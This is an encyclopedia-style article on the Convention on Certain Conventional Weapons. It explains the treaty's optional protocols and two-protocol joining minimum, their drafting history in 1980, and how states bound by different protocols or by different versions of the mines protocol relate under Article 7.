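# Optional acceptance of protocols under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

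## The Convention and its protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty in the laws of war. States adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. It deals with weapons, other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, that injure soldiers more cruelly than any military purpose requires or that hit civilians and soldiers alike. The treaty's full title describes such weapons as "excessively injurious" or as having "indiscriminate effects". In March 2025 the Convention bound 128 states as parties ("High Contracting Parties" in its text), according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the membership list of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

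The Convention's rules on weapons are in five annexed agreements, called protocols, and its main text bans no weapon. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. A state joins the Convention by accepting any two or more protocols. Two parties to the Convention can therefore have few weapons rules in common, or none.

Robert Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traces this design to the reaction against the weapons of the Indochina war and to drafts that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prepared in the early 1970s. At a diplomatic conference on the laws of war between 1974 and 1977, neutral and developing states such as Sweden and Mexico wanted to ban a range of anti-personnel weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies either opposed this or wanted to discuss it in another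 forum. The conference passed the matter to the United Nations. When it became clear that states would agree on only a few kinds of weapon, the negotiators settled on an "umbrella" made up of a general text and a few protocols, with room to add more. They adopted three protocols in 1980. A fourth followed in 1995 and a fifth in 2003.

### What the Convention itself contains

The general text has eleven articles (ICRC, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2005). They set out which conflicts the rules cover, how a state joins, what happens when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, and how parties change the text or leave. In *Convention of 10 October 1980 on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (2010), the humanitarian lawyer Yves Sandoz describes the Convention as above all "technical support" for its protocols, which he says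 is why no state can accept it alone.

The Convention itself places very few direct obligations on a party's armed forces. Article 6 obliges parties to spread knowledge of the Convention and of the protocols they have accepted, and to include them in military instruction. As Mathews points out, it does not oblige them to write the rules into field manuals or to punish soldiers who break them. Nor does the Convention provide any means of checking compliance. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to verify the facts of alleged violations, but the proposal failed to win consensus. When they signed, France and Italy stated their regret, and China complained that the lack of verification weakened the treaty's binding force. These statements appear in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, the official table of acceptances.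 The general text still lacks such provisions, and the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* lists no verification or enforcement mechanism and no formal process for resolving compliance concerns.

The rules on amendment and withdrawal also treat each protocol separately. Any party may propose an amendment to the Convention, or to a protocol that binds it, and a conference meets if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree. Only states that have accepted a protocol may adopt amendments to it. A party may withdraw from a single protocol or from the whole Convention, and withdrawing from the Convention ends all its protocols for that state. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but if the state is then at war, its obligations last at least until the fighting or occupation ends.

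### The five protocols

Protocol I (1980) is one sentence long. It prohibits any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body, such as splinters of glass or plastic, which a surgeon would struggle to find. The ban depends on the weapon's primary effect, and Canada and Israel both recorded their understanding that it therefore allows plastic in a detonator or another part not designed to injure. Sandoz considers the protocol of minor importance because such projectiles are not widely used.

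Protocol II covers landmines, booby-traps (apparently harmless objects that kill or injure whoever disturbs them) and similar devices. It exists in two versions. The 1980 version restricted these weapons without banning them. It forbade indiscriminate use and required that mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery either carry a mechanism to destroy or disable them or be delivered precisely and recorded. It applied only to wars between states.

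The amended version of 1996 is much stricter and extends to internal conflicts. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that common detectors cannot find, and its technical annex requires a signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. Anti-personnel mines laid outside fenced, marked and guarded areas must destroy themselves. No more than one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days, and with a back-up mechanism no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Parties must also clear mined areas under their control once the fighting stops, report every year, and provide for the punishment of people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules. States with old stocks could, on accepting the protocol, defer the detection and self-destruction standards for up to nine years from its entry into force. According to UNODA, the protocol is also the only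 legally binding instrument that covers improvised explosive devices.

The 1980 version of Protocol II remains in force for a limited number of states that have not accepted the 1996 amended version, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. States bound by the 1980 version must explicitly consent to the amended one, but new parties can accept the 1996 version directly.

Protocol III (1980) covers incendiary weapons, which are designed primarily to start fires or burn people. It prohibits using them against civilians in all circumstances and dropping them from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. A party may use ground-launched incendiaries on such a target if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The definition excludes smoke shells, flares and other munitions whose burning effect is incidental.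 The protocol gives soldiers almost no protection, which was another of China's complaints on signing. The states that had pushed hardest for the Convention had wanted a complete ban.

Protocol IV (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, and their transfer to any state or non-state entity. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of other military lasers, such as those aimed at optical equipment, though parties must take feasible precautions against it. Observers at the time considered the protocol a landmark because it came before any army had used such a weapon in battle. According to Mathews, several countries had been developing them and some had apparently reached production.

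Protocol V (2003) deals with explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and smaller munitions that failed to explode or that an army left behind, but it bans no weapons. Whoever controls the land must mark and clear it after the fighting. A party that fired the ordnance but no longer holds the ground must help "where feasible", with money, equipment or people. Parties must also record what they fired and where, "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". Similar qualifiers appear throughout the text, and the annex on making munitions more reliable is voluntary. The clearance duties apply only to remnants that date from after the protocol took effect for the state where they lie. For older remnants, an affected party has a right to seek help, which other parties must give if they are in a position to. Cluster bombs had prompted the talks, according to Sandoz, but negotiators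 could not reach consensus on a ban and agreed instead on rules for clearing up afterwards.

### The 2001 amendment

As first adopted, the Convention applied to wars between states, military occupation, and wars of national liberation, but not to civil wars. States had defended this limit with arguments about sovereignty that Sandoz calls unconvincing. It left a large gap, since most armed conflicts are internal.

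On 21 December 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to extend the Convention and its protocols to internal armed conflicts, though not to riots or isolated acts of violence (United Nations, *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, 2001). Each side in such a conflict, including rebel forces, has to observe the rules. The amendment entered into force on 18 May 2004, six months after the twentieth state accepted it.

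The amendment applies only to states that accept it separately. China did so in 2003, and the United Nations record of acceptances lists Russia in 2007 and the United States in 2009. By March 2025, 90 of the 128 parties had accepted it. For the other 38, Protocols I, III and IV still do not apply to civil wars under the treaty text. The amended Protocol II and Protocol V do, because each has its own clause on internal conflicts. A state can also choose to apply its protocols to internal conflicts, as Israel declared it would when it joined in 1995. A party's obligations therefore depend on which protocols it has accepted, which version of Protocol II it has, and whether it has accepted the amendment.

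### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Adopting a text at a conference does not bind any state. Governments usually then sign the text to signal that they intend to join. The CCW was open for signature for twelve months from 10 April 1981, and fifty states signed.

A state that signed the Convention must also ratify it to be bound by the weapons rules. To ratify, the state completes its own procedure, which generally involves parliament, and then deposits a formal document with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for the same step. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same effect. The signing period closed long ago, so newcomers join this way. New states may also succeed to a treaty that bound their predecessor, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did in 1993.

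Years can pass between signature and ratification. Afghanistan signed on the day the Convention opened for signature and ratified in August 2017. Egypt, Sudan and Viet Nam signed the same day and Nigeria signed in January 1982, but none of the four has ratified.

The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary of the CCW, who receives documents, tells all states about them, and calls a conference when enough parties want one. This work is mostly clerical, but the records determine each state's obligations, because each state formally notifies the depositary which protocols it consents to be bound by. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a kit for governments thinking of joining, includes a model form for this notice. The form lists the protocols in square brackets for the government to choose from, and a footnote gives the minimum of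 two. A state may accept more protocols at any time.

The Convention and each of its protocols also enter into force separately. The Convention took effect six months after the twentieth ratification or accession. Each protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have given notice of their consent to be bound by it. A state that joins later is bound six months after its own notice.

### Package treaties and optional acceptance

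Many treaties are package treaties, which a state must accept whole or not at all. One example is the 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, which about a hundred states negotiated after the amended Protocol II had stopped short of a ban. It prohibits using, stockpiling, producing and transferring these mines and requires parties to destroy the ones they have. A government that is willing to stop exporting mines but wants to keep a stockpile cannot accept only the ban on transfers.

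Optional acceptance lets each state choose which parts of a treaty bind it. It differs from a reservation, which is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a provision. A state making a reservation chooses the provision itself, whereas the drafters of a treaty with optional protocols decide in advance which parts states may decline. Such treaties usually have a compulsory core that every member must accept. In the CCW, that core is the eleven general articles, which contain no rules on weapons.

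The argument for letting states choose among the protocols is that rules on weapons do little good unless the states that own the weapons accept them. The Convention's preamble expresses the wish that all states join, "especially the militarily significant States". A government that rejects the rules on incendiaries may still accept those on mines, but it would stay out altogether if it had to accept every protocol. Jean Pictet, vice-president of the ICRC, defended modest aims on similar grounds in 1976. In a passage that Mathews quotes, he preferred "relatively minor results" with general agreement to projects that dazzle on paper but are worthless in practice.

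The worry is that states will choose the protocols that require the least of them. A state that accepts Protocols I and IV gives up one weapon that few armies wanted and another that, as far as Sandoz knew in 2010, nobody had ever used. It adds one to the number of parties, as does a state that accepts the amended Protocol II and Protocol V and may therefore have to replace its mines, clear land and file reports every year.

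Optional acceptance may affect both breadth, meaning how many states are bound and which ones, and depth, meaning how far a commitment makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. These effects need different evidence. A list of members helps measure breadth, but it would need to be compared with the states that would have joined a package on the same weapons, and no list of those exists. Membership alone provides almost no evidence of depth, which depends on which protocols each state accepted and what it was doing with those weapons before.

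## How a state joins: the two-protocol minimum

Article 4(3) of the text annexed to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) sets the two-protocol minimum. Consent to each protocol is "optional for each State", but a state must accept "any two or more" when it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. Each protocol counts equally towards the minimum, including Protocol I, which is a single sentence.

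When the Convention had three protocols, a state could choose from four combinations: I and II, I and III, II and III, or all three. With five protocols, there are 26 combinations if the two versions of Protocol II count as one.

### From deposit to withdrawal

After joining, a party may accept more protocols under Article 4(4). It can accept them one at a time, because the two-protocol minimum applies only on joining. The Convention does not require it to ratify again, only to notify the Secretary-General, although its own constitution may require further steps.

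Each protocol a party accepts becomes, for that party, "an integral part of this Convention" (Article 4(5)). The Convention therefore includes more protocols for some parties than for others, and the drafters had to account for this in other articles. Morocco, for instance, proposed a duty to teach the rules to the armed forces, and the working group's version of it covered the Convention and its protocols without distinction. Delegates understood this to mean only the protocols that a state had accepted, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980). The final Article 6 states that limit explicitly.

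If a state deposits its instrument on 1 March and accepts Protocols I and III, the Convention and both protocols bind it from 1 September. If it accepts Protocol V on 10 January of the next year, Protocol V binds it from 10 July.

This timetable assumes that the protocols are already in force. Under Article 5(3), each protocol needs twenty consents, whether states give them on joining the Convention or later. The Convention's own twenty ratifications are counted separately, so it could have entered into force with no weapons rules in force under it. Twenty states accepting two protocols each would give forty consents, which could have been split 14, 13 and 13 across the three original protocols, leaving each short of twenty. In fact, all three took effect on the same day as the Convention.

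A party can withdraw under Article 9 from one protocol or all of them without giving reasons. If its one-year notice period ends during a war, its obligations can continue after the fighting until the people whom the laws of war protect have gone home or resettled. If a protocol has rules about United Nations missions, obligations under it last until the mission in the area has ended. In 1980, Protocol II was the only protocol with such rules. It obliges the warring sides, on request and as far as they are able, to protect peacekeepers from mines. A withdrawal affects only the state that withdraws, and does not release it from obligations that a war had already created for acts it committed before the withdrawal took effect.

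### How the minimum entered the text

The negotiators planned for optional protocols before they knew what the protocols would contain. When the conference first met, in September 1979, it asked a working group to prepare a convention to which it could attach "optional protocols or clauses". Mexico had suggested such a convention a few months earlier, at the end of the last preparatory session. The Dutch delegate, Frits Kalshoven, recalled this in the closing debate of 1980, recorded in the United Nations' *Acta resumida de la 12ª sesión* (1980), the Spanish summary record of the final meeting. Most delegates at the preparatory stage felt they would need a general treaty, but its structure would depend on how many weapons rules they could agree on, according to the United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1980.

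The 1979 session ran out of time. The working group met again from 16 September 1980 under its chairman, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico. By 3 October it had held ten formal meetings, and de Icaza had met seven more times with the sponsors of proposals and other interested delegations. The report the group adopted that day, dated 6 October, records in two sentences that several delegations had proposed requiring each party to accept at least two protocols, and that other delegations found this unacceptable. It does not identify the delegations on either side or give their arguments. De Icaza told the group that he had left such details out to avoid complicating negotiations that were still going on.

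The dispute was over six days later, on 9 October, when the working group adopted a complete draft of the Convention that included the two-protocol minimum. The draft is in an addendum to the group's report, whose Russian text is the United Nations' *Доклад Рабочей группы Конференции по общему договору* (1980). The draft came out of informal consultations held after 3 October, which the addendum mentions but does not describe. The objectors must have given way in those talks, since the conference worked by consensus and any of them could have blocked the draft.

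The last day was hurried. The United Nations' *Report of the Drafting Committee* (1980) records that the committee received the complete draft only on 9 October. On 10 October it approved a Convention and three protocols in six languages. The plenary opened at 9.20 that evening, changed the Convention's title and adopted the rest. The Soviet delegate reserved the right to correct the Russian version because his delegation had not had time to examine it closely.

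In that one day the drafting committee also changed the rule for when protocols would enter into force. Under the draft of 9 October, the Convention, its protocols and any later protocols would all enter into force after the same twenty ratifications. A protocol that no state had accepted could therefore have entered into force, if all twenty states had chosen the other two. The committee's own text, the United Nations' *Draft Convention* (1980), sets a separate threshold of twenty for each protocol. The committee gave no reason for the change in its report, but a shared threshold makes little sense when states may choose which protocols to accept.

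The United Nations yearbook later described the articles on signature, ratification and entry into force as standard provisions, and said that only entry into force had needed prolonged negotiation. This is hard to reconcile with the working group's report, which shows that some delegations still found the two-protocol minimum unacceptable a week before the negotiations ended. The dispute over the minimum may have been real but too short to count as prolonged negotiation.

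### Why two

None of these documents gives a reason for choosing two. Of the first seventeen speakers in the closing debate, only Canada's delegate touched on the matter, saying he would have preferred every party to accept all three protocols. His remark makes it harder to guess who had objected to the minimum and why. A delegation could have objected to "at least two" because it wanted a free choice or because it wanted a package treaty.

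The most obvious purpose of the two-protocol minimum would have been to stop states from joining on Protocol I alone. A government could otherwise have become a party to the Convention by giving up weapons that it almost certainly did not have. Delegates knew how little Protocol I required. Mexico and Switzerland had proposed a broader ban in 1976, and de Icaza told the closing meeting that probably no weapon in the world was of the kind that the final text prohibited. New Zealand's delegate said that such weapons were not widespread but might one day enter arsenals. Kalshoven, speaking for the members of the European Communities, recalled that the proposal had caused almost no debate. Ghana's delegate took it more seriously and ranked these weapons among the most inhumane known.

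The two-protocol minimum prevented a state from joining by accepting only Protocol I. Each of the four selections open to a state in 1980 included Protocol II, on mines, or Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, and both limited weapons that armies actually used. The delegates who proposed the minimum can hardly have missed this effect, but that is an inference. Delegations that wanted only to stop states from joining without accepting such limits could have required every party to accept Protocol II or Protocol III, but the rule they got treats all protocols alike.

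In 1980, the minimum of two also guaranteed that any two parties would have at least one protocol in common, an effect that may or may not have been deliberate. If there are *n* protocols and every party must accept at least *m*, any two parties share at least 2*m* − *n*, whenever that number is positive. With three protocols and a minimum of two, the result is one. A minimum of one would not have guaranteed any overlap, because one state could have accepted only the rules on mines and its neighbour only those on incendiaries.

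Even with the original three protocols, the guarantee that any two parties would share one was weak, because the shared protocol could be Protocol I. A state with Protocols I and II and a state with Protocols I and III had only the ban on undetectable fragments in common. The guarantee also depended on there being exactly three protocols. Once there were four, two parties could each accept two and share none. A state could also now combine Protocol I with the ban on blinding lasers and avoid the rules on both mines and incendiaries, which the minimum had previously prevented. A minimum of "more than half of the protocols" would have preserved the overlap however many protocols states added. With five protocols, that minimum would now be three.

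Timing may help to explain why the objectors gave way. When the working group recorded the disagreement on 3 October, it was still uncertain whether there would be a protocol on incendiary weapons. The delegations could not agree on how far to protect civilians who live near military targets. According to the United Nations yearbook, they resolved this only towards the end, when the United States agreed to prohibit attacks on such targets with any air-dropped incendiary weapon, not just napalm and similar flame weapons. The working group on incendiaries finished its report on 7 October. Without that agreement the Convention would have had only two protocols, and a state required to accept "at least two" would have had to accept both. With a third protocol, each state could leave one out. A delegation that wanted room to choose therefore had good reason to refuse the minimum on 3 October and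 accept it on 9 October, though no delegate is on record as making this connection.

Earlier treaties, such as the European Social Charter of 1961, also required their members to accept a minimum number of provisions.

### The permanent members of the Security Council

The two-protocol minimum set how much each state had to accept. Delegations argued for longer about how many states, and which ones, had to join before the treaty took effect. Mexico wanted only two to five ratifications, because these were humanitarian rules and should apply soon. The United States preferred about forty, so that the rules would apply more widely and have more credibility when they began. Mongolia cared less about the number than about having the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) among the states that ratified.

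Mongolia's proposal reflected the view of some delegations that the treaty would be effective only if the militarily significant states took part, above all the five permanent members of the Security Council. Others, according to the United Nations working-group report, strongly objected to giving those five a special status in a convention of this kind, or to giving any group of states special rights or responsibilities. The condition would have let each permanent member prevent the treaty from entering into force for any state by not ratifying it.

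On 29 September de Icaza proposed that supporters of the condition accept a mention of the five permanent members in the preamble instead of a legal requirement. The preamble would list them among the states whose participation was especially desirable, and the article on entry into force would require twenty ratifications from any states. The group did not agree to this either. The final text also omits the permanent members from the preamble, which refers only to "the militarily significant States".

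That phrase was a compromise. China wanted the preamble to assign a special responsibility to the two states with the largest conventional arsenals, meaning the Soviet Union and the United States. Hungary and Soviet Ukraine preferred a general statement that major military powers should take part. The agreed wording singles out such states without naming any and imposes no duty on them.

Mongolia and its supporters did not insist on their condition in the last stage of the talks, which, according to the yearbook, made it much easier to reconcile the other two positions. Twenty already had wide support by then, and it became the final number once delegations had agreed how parties could later amend the Convention and add to it. Those procedures could begin only after entry into force, so a low threshold was especially important to delegations that hoped to strengthen the rules soon.

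If nothing else had changed, the condition would have delayed the Convention's entry into force from December 1983 to September 1995. China and the Soviet Union ratified in 1982, France in 1988, and the United Kingdom and the United States in early 1995. With a separate condition for each protocol, Protocol III would not have entered into force until 2009, when the United States accepted it. The condition might have pushed the slower governments to ratify sooner, but it would also have given them more power over the treaty for as long as they delayed.

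The condition would also have done little to deepen states' commitments. It concerned ratification, and under Article 4(3) a permanent member could have ratified by accepting whichever two protocols restricted it least.

### What the text leaves open

Article 4(3) is short, and the delegates settled it in a few days. It leaves some doubt about what counts as a protocol and how long the minimum lasts.

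The phrase "these Protocols" in Article 4(3) is hard to limit to the three protocols that existed when the Convention was drafted. Article 4(3) refers to the protocols "annexed to this Convention", and under Article 8 any additional protocol "shall be annexed thereto". Article 8 also provides that new protocols enter into force under Article 5(3), which counts the consents that states give under Article 4(3) when they join. A state must therefore be able to choose a new protocol when it deposits its instrument.

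The drafting history supports the same reading. In the draft of 9 October, the article on entry into force distinguished between the annexed protocols and "any subsequent protocols", which a lawyer could have used to argue that only the original three were annexed. The drafting committee removed the distinction the next day. Practice also supports this reading, since the ICRC's model notice for joining states has one list of protocols and one minimum of two. Protocols IV and V therefore count toward the minimum, and a state may join by accepting only those two, without any of the three protocols adopted in 1980.

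The 1980 and 1996 versions of Protocol II are better counted as one protocol toward the minimum. A government that accepted both could claim to have met it, because states consent to each version separately and each has its own list of parties. But Article 8 lets parties add a new protocol only for "other categories of conventional weapons not covered by the existing annexed Protocols", and Protocol II already covered mines. The 1996 text could therefore enter the Convention only as an amendment, the other route under Article 8, which makes it a stricter form of the same protocol.

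Amended Protocol II can clearly count as one of the two required protocols. South Korea joined in 2001 by accepting Protocol I and amended Protocol II, but not the original Protocol II. Whether the original and amended versions together would meet the minimum matters only to a state that wants to accept rules on mines alone, and no accession seems to have depended on the question. The strongest objection to such an accession would be that the state had accepted rules on only one kind of weapon, which the minimum prevents in every other case.

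Read literally, the Convention lets a party drop below two protocols after joining, though some doubt remains. Article 4(3) requires two protocols only "at the time of the deposit", and Article 9(1) allows a party to denounce the Convention "or any of its annexed Protocols" without requiring it to keep a minimum number. A state could join with Protocols I and II and then leave Protocol II. It would first have to become a party, six months after its deposit, and then give a year's notice. The minimum would therefore still bind it to the rules on mines for at least one year.

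This was probably an accident of drafting. The working group had agreed on the withdrawal article by 26 September, when the minimum was still in dispute, so it had no agreed minimum to protect. Its version remained in the draft of 9 October and covered a state that denounced "the Convention and its protocols" or "any subsequent protocol". Read strictly, this allowed a state to leave a later protocol separately, but to leave the original ones only along with the Convention. The drafting committee's text of 10 October allows withdrawal from any protocol separately, presumably to match the way states accept them. The change also allowed a state to undo the choice of protocols that Article 4(3) had just made compulsory.

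The Convention arguably implies that a party must keep a minimum number of protocols. A minimum that a state can abandon after a year does not achieve much, and Sandoz's view that the Convention exists to support its protocols suggests that a party should always have some. However, the drafters provided that a state leaving the Convention also leaves every protocol, and they wrote no converse rule. No party seems to have withdrawn from a protocol, so the point remains untested. A state that withdrew from all of them would still be a High Contracting Party. It would have a say in amending the Convention and a duty to teach the general articles to its soldiers, but it would not be bound by any rule on any weapon under the treaty.

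## What binds two states that accepted different protocols

When two parties to the Convention go to war with each other, they are bound by the protocols that both have accepted, and generally not by a protocol that only one has accepted. Article 7 sets out these rules and also lets a state or a liberation movement bring a protocol into force for a particular war.

### How Article 7 works

If only some of the states in a war have accepted a protocol, it still binds those states "in their mutual relations" under Article 7(1). The earlier Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party, so one belligerent outside the convention could release all the others from it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped that condition, and Article 7(1) does the same for each CCW protocol.

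Article 7(2) implies that a party need not observe a protocol when it fights a state that has not accepted it, although Article 7(1) does not say so outright. Under Article 7(2), the party must observe the protocol towards that state if the state "accepts and applies" it and notifies the Secretary-General, who must immediately inform the parties concerned. The state would gain nothing by giving notice if the party were already bound. The same argument counts against reading Protocol III's prohibition of some attacks "in all circumstances" as covering wars against states that have not accepted it, though a lawyer might read it that way.

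Both states outside the Convention and parties that have not accepted the protocol in question can use Article 7(2). Unlike joining, this does not require a state to accept at least two protocols or wait six months. But the state must apply the protocol as well as accept it, so one that broke the rules would arguably lose the benefit of them. Its notice also cannot bind an enemy to a protocol the enemy has not accepted, because a party is bound only by the protocols "in force for it".

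The Netherlands proposed this text in 1980 to replace a draft article on provisional application. According to the United Nations working-group report, delegates had objected that the earlier draft gave the Secretary-General a role he could not easily perform, and that no article could have any effect before the Convention was in force. The Dutch therefore limited Article 7 to wars in which at least one belligerent was a party to the Convention, and put an appeal covering other wars in a separate draft resolution.

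Article 7(4) deals with wars that peoples fight against colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty unrelated to the CCW's own Protocol I, classes these as international conflicts. A liberation movement cannot ratify the CCW, but it can undertake to apply the Convention and "the relevant annexed Protocols" together with the Geneva Conventions. The rules then bind both sides immediately. The movement must also undertake to apply Additional Protocol I if the state has accepted it, but Article 7(4)(b) lets the movement bring the CCW into force even if the state has not.

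One alternative in an informal draft of 30 September 1980 would have let a movement choose "one or more" protocols, much as states do. The final wording most naturally means that the movement accepts whichever protocols the state has accepted.

Article 7(4)(b) was unwelcome to governments that had stayed out of Additional Protocol I because they did not want to give such movements legal standing. The governments that object most have excluded or limited it, so Article 7(4) has little force against them. Israel, Türkiye and Singapore exclude the whole of Article 7(4), according to the declarations in the United Nations table of acceptances. The United States excludes only subparagraph (b), which is enough because subparagraph (a) applies only to states that have accepted Additional Protocol I. France limited the effect of subparagraph (b) to the minimum rules that the Geneva Conventions set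 for civil wars. The United Kingdom will not consider itself bound by a movement's declaration unless it has expressly recognised the movement as genuinely representing a people at war.

### An example with three parties

The United States, South Korea and Türkiye fought on the same side in the Korean War, but they have since accepted different protocols. The official French-language tables of acceptances are the United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi de certaines armes classiques* for the three protocols of 1980, the United Nations' *Protocole sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi des mines* for the amended Protocol II, the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* for Protocol IV and the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre* for Protocol V. They give these years of consent:

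| Protocol | United States | South Korea | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (undetectable fragments) | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 |
| II, original (mines) | 1995 | – | – |
| II, amended (mines) | 1999 | 2001 | 2005 |
| III (incendiary weapons) | 2009 | – | – |
| IV (blinding lasers) | 2009 | – | 2005 |
| V (explosive remnants) | 2009 | 2008 | – |

These protocols hold for each pair:

- United States and South Korea: Protocol I, the amended Protocol II and Protocol V.
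- United States and Türkiye: Protocol I, the amended Protocol II and Protocol IV.
- South Korea and Türkiye: Protocol I and the amended Protocol II.

The United States has accepted every protocol, so in each of its two pairs, both states are bound by the protocols the other state has accepted. Protocol III does not apply between the states in any of the three pairs.

If Türkiye, South Korea and the United States fight as a coalition, the protocols that each shares with the enemy matter more than those they share with one another. Suppose the enemy has accepted all five protocols, including the amended version of Protocol II. All three allies must observe Protocol I and the amended Protocol II. Türkiye must also observe Protocol IV, South Korea must observe Protocol V, and the United States must observe Protocols III, IV and V. Under Article 7(1), the United States remains bound by Protocol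 III even though its allies have not accepted it.

The three armies would therefore fight the same enemy under different rules. South Korean aircraft could drop incendiary bombs on a barracks in the middle of a town without breaching the Convention, whereas American aircraft could do so only within the terms of a US reservation to Protocol III. The Convention would bar the enemy from using blinding lasers against American or Turkish soldiers, but not against South Koreans in the same trench. After the fighting, the United States and South Korea would be responsible for unexploded munitions in any territory they controlled, a duty set out in UNODA's *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*. Under the Convention, Türkiye would be responsible only for the mines, booby-traps and similar devices that the amended Protocol II covers.

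None of the protocols would govern fighting against North Korea, which has never joined the Convention. North Korea could change this under Article 7(2). If it accepted and applied Protocol I and gave notice, the United States, Türkiye and South Korea would all have to observe that protocol towards it. If it did the same for Protocol IV, only the United States and Türkiye would have to observe it.

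Some duties apply regardless of who is fighting. For example, Protocol IV's ban on transfers prohibits the United States and Türkiye from supplying blinding lasers to South Korea. When they accepted the amended Protocol II, Ireland, Germany and several other states also declared that they would observe at all times any of its provisions that can apply in peacetime. Their declarations are in Overheid.nl's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database.

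A shared protocol may not bind two parties to each other if one does not recognise the other as a state. The State of Palestine joined the Convention in January 2015 with Protocols I and III. Within days the United States, Israel and Canada, all parties to Protocol I, told the Secretary-General that Palestine did not qualify as a state and could not join. The United States added that it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine under the Convention or the two protocols. Overheid.nl's database page on the original mines protocol, *Protocol on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of mines*, reproduces the three notes.

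### The two versions of Protocol II

Mines are the hardest case because two states can both have accepted Protocol II without accepting the same text. Cuba has accepted only the original version, South Korea and Türkiye only the amended version, and the United States both.

Under the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it (Article 40(4)). When one state has accepted two successive treaties and another state only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations (Article 30(4)(b)). The original Protocol II therefore applies between the United States and Cuba, and it does not require either state to make its anti-personnel mines detectable for the other's benefit. An army that followed the amended version against every enemy would generally also satisfy the original, so the difference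 matters mainly to a government that wants to use the looser rules.

South Korea and Cuba have both accepted Protocols I and V, but South Korea accepted only the amended version of Protocol II and Cuba only the original. Whether any treaty rules on mines apply between them depends on Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention. Under that provision, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has taken effect becomes a party to the amended treaty. Unless it expresses a different intention, it also counts as a party to the unamended treaty in its relations with states that have not accepted the amendment. South Korea joined in 2001, after the amended Protocol II entered into force in December 1998, so under this rule the original version would bind it in its relations with Cuba.

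South Korea and Cuba probably have no treaty rules on mines between them, although each has accepted limits on these weapons. No court appears to have decided the point. The best argument for the opposite view is that the 1996 text entered the CCW as an amendment and not as a new protocol. But the Vienna Convention's rules on amendment do not apply where a treaty provides otherwise, and the CCW requires a state to give notice of its consent to each protocol. It would be odd to hold a state to a text it left out of its notice when the treaty lets states choose. The United Nations tables do not list South Korea as a party to the original version, and the ICRC ratification kit mentions no remaining duties under that version for new parties that accept only the amended one. Either state could establish common rules by accepting the other's version or, in wartime, by giving notice under Article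 7(2).

Abderrazzak Laassel of Morocco, who coordinated expert talks on the amended protocol, examined how the parties could end the original version. His report, the United Nations' *Operation and status of the Protocol* (2010), said the original had failed to prevent the humanitarian crisis caused by landmines and confused governments that might otherwise join. Three states had accepted the original after the amended version was in force.

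Laassel identified two legal ways to end the original protocol. All the parties could agree to end it, or they could rely on Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, under which a later treaty can replace an earlier one if all the parties to the earlier one conclude it. Both routes therefore depended on the twelve states that had accepted only the original version. Eleven told Laassel they were considering the amended version. The twelfth considered the amended version's standards weaker than those of the Ottawa Convention.

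The next coordinator's proposal reached the Review Conference as the United Nations' draft *Decision on the status of the original Protocol II* (2011), but the original protocol remains in force. Only three of the twelve states (Serbia, Montenegro and Mauritius) have since accepted the amended version, and Malawi accepted the original when it joined the Convention in 2022. Ending the original would simplify the treaty but remove the only CCW rules on mines that apply between the United States and states such as Cuba.

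### What still applies without a protocol

A state that has not accepted a protocol still has obligations about how it uses the weapons that protocol covers. Under Article 2, nothing in the Convention or its protocols detracts from a party's other obligations under the laws of war, some of which come from other treaties. Mexico, for instance, has not accepted the amended Protocol II, but the Ottawa Convention bans it from using anti-personnel mines at all. The Ottawa Convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines or booby-traps, so accepting the amended protocol would still add to Mexico's obligations.

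Other obligations come from customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice generally and accept it as law. Custom binds states without any notice of consent. The Convention's preamble refers to it as protection for civilians and soldiers in cases that no treaty covers. Its general rules apply to every weapon:

- Distinction: armed forces must direct attacks only at soldiers and military targets, and may not use weapons that cannot be aimed at them.
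- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Unnecessary suffering: armed forces may not use weapons that by their nature injure soldiers more than any military purpose requires.

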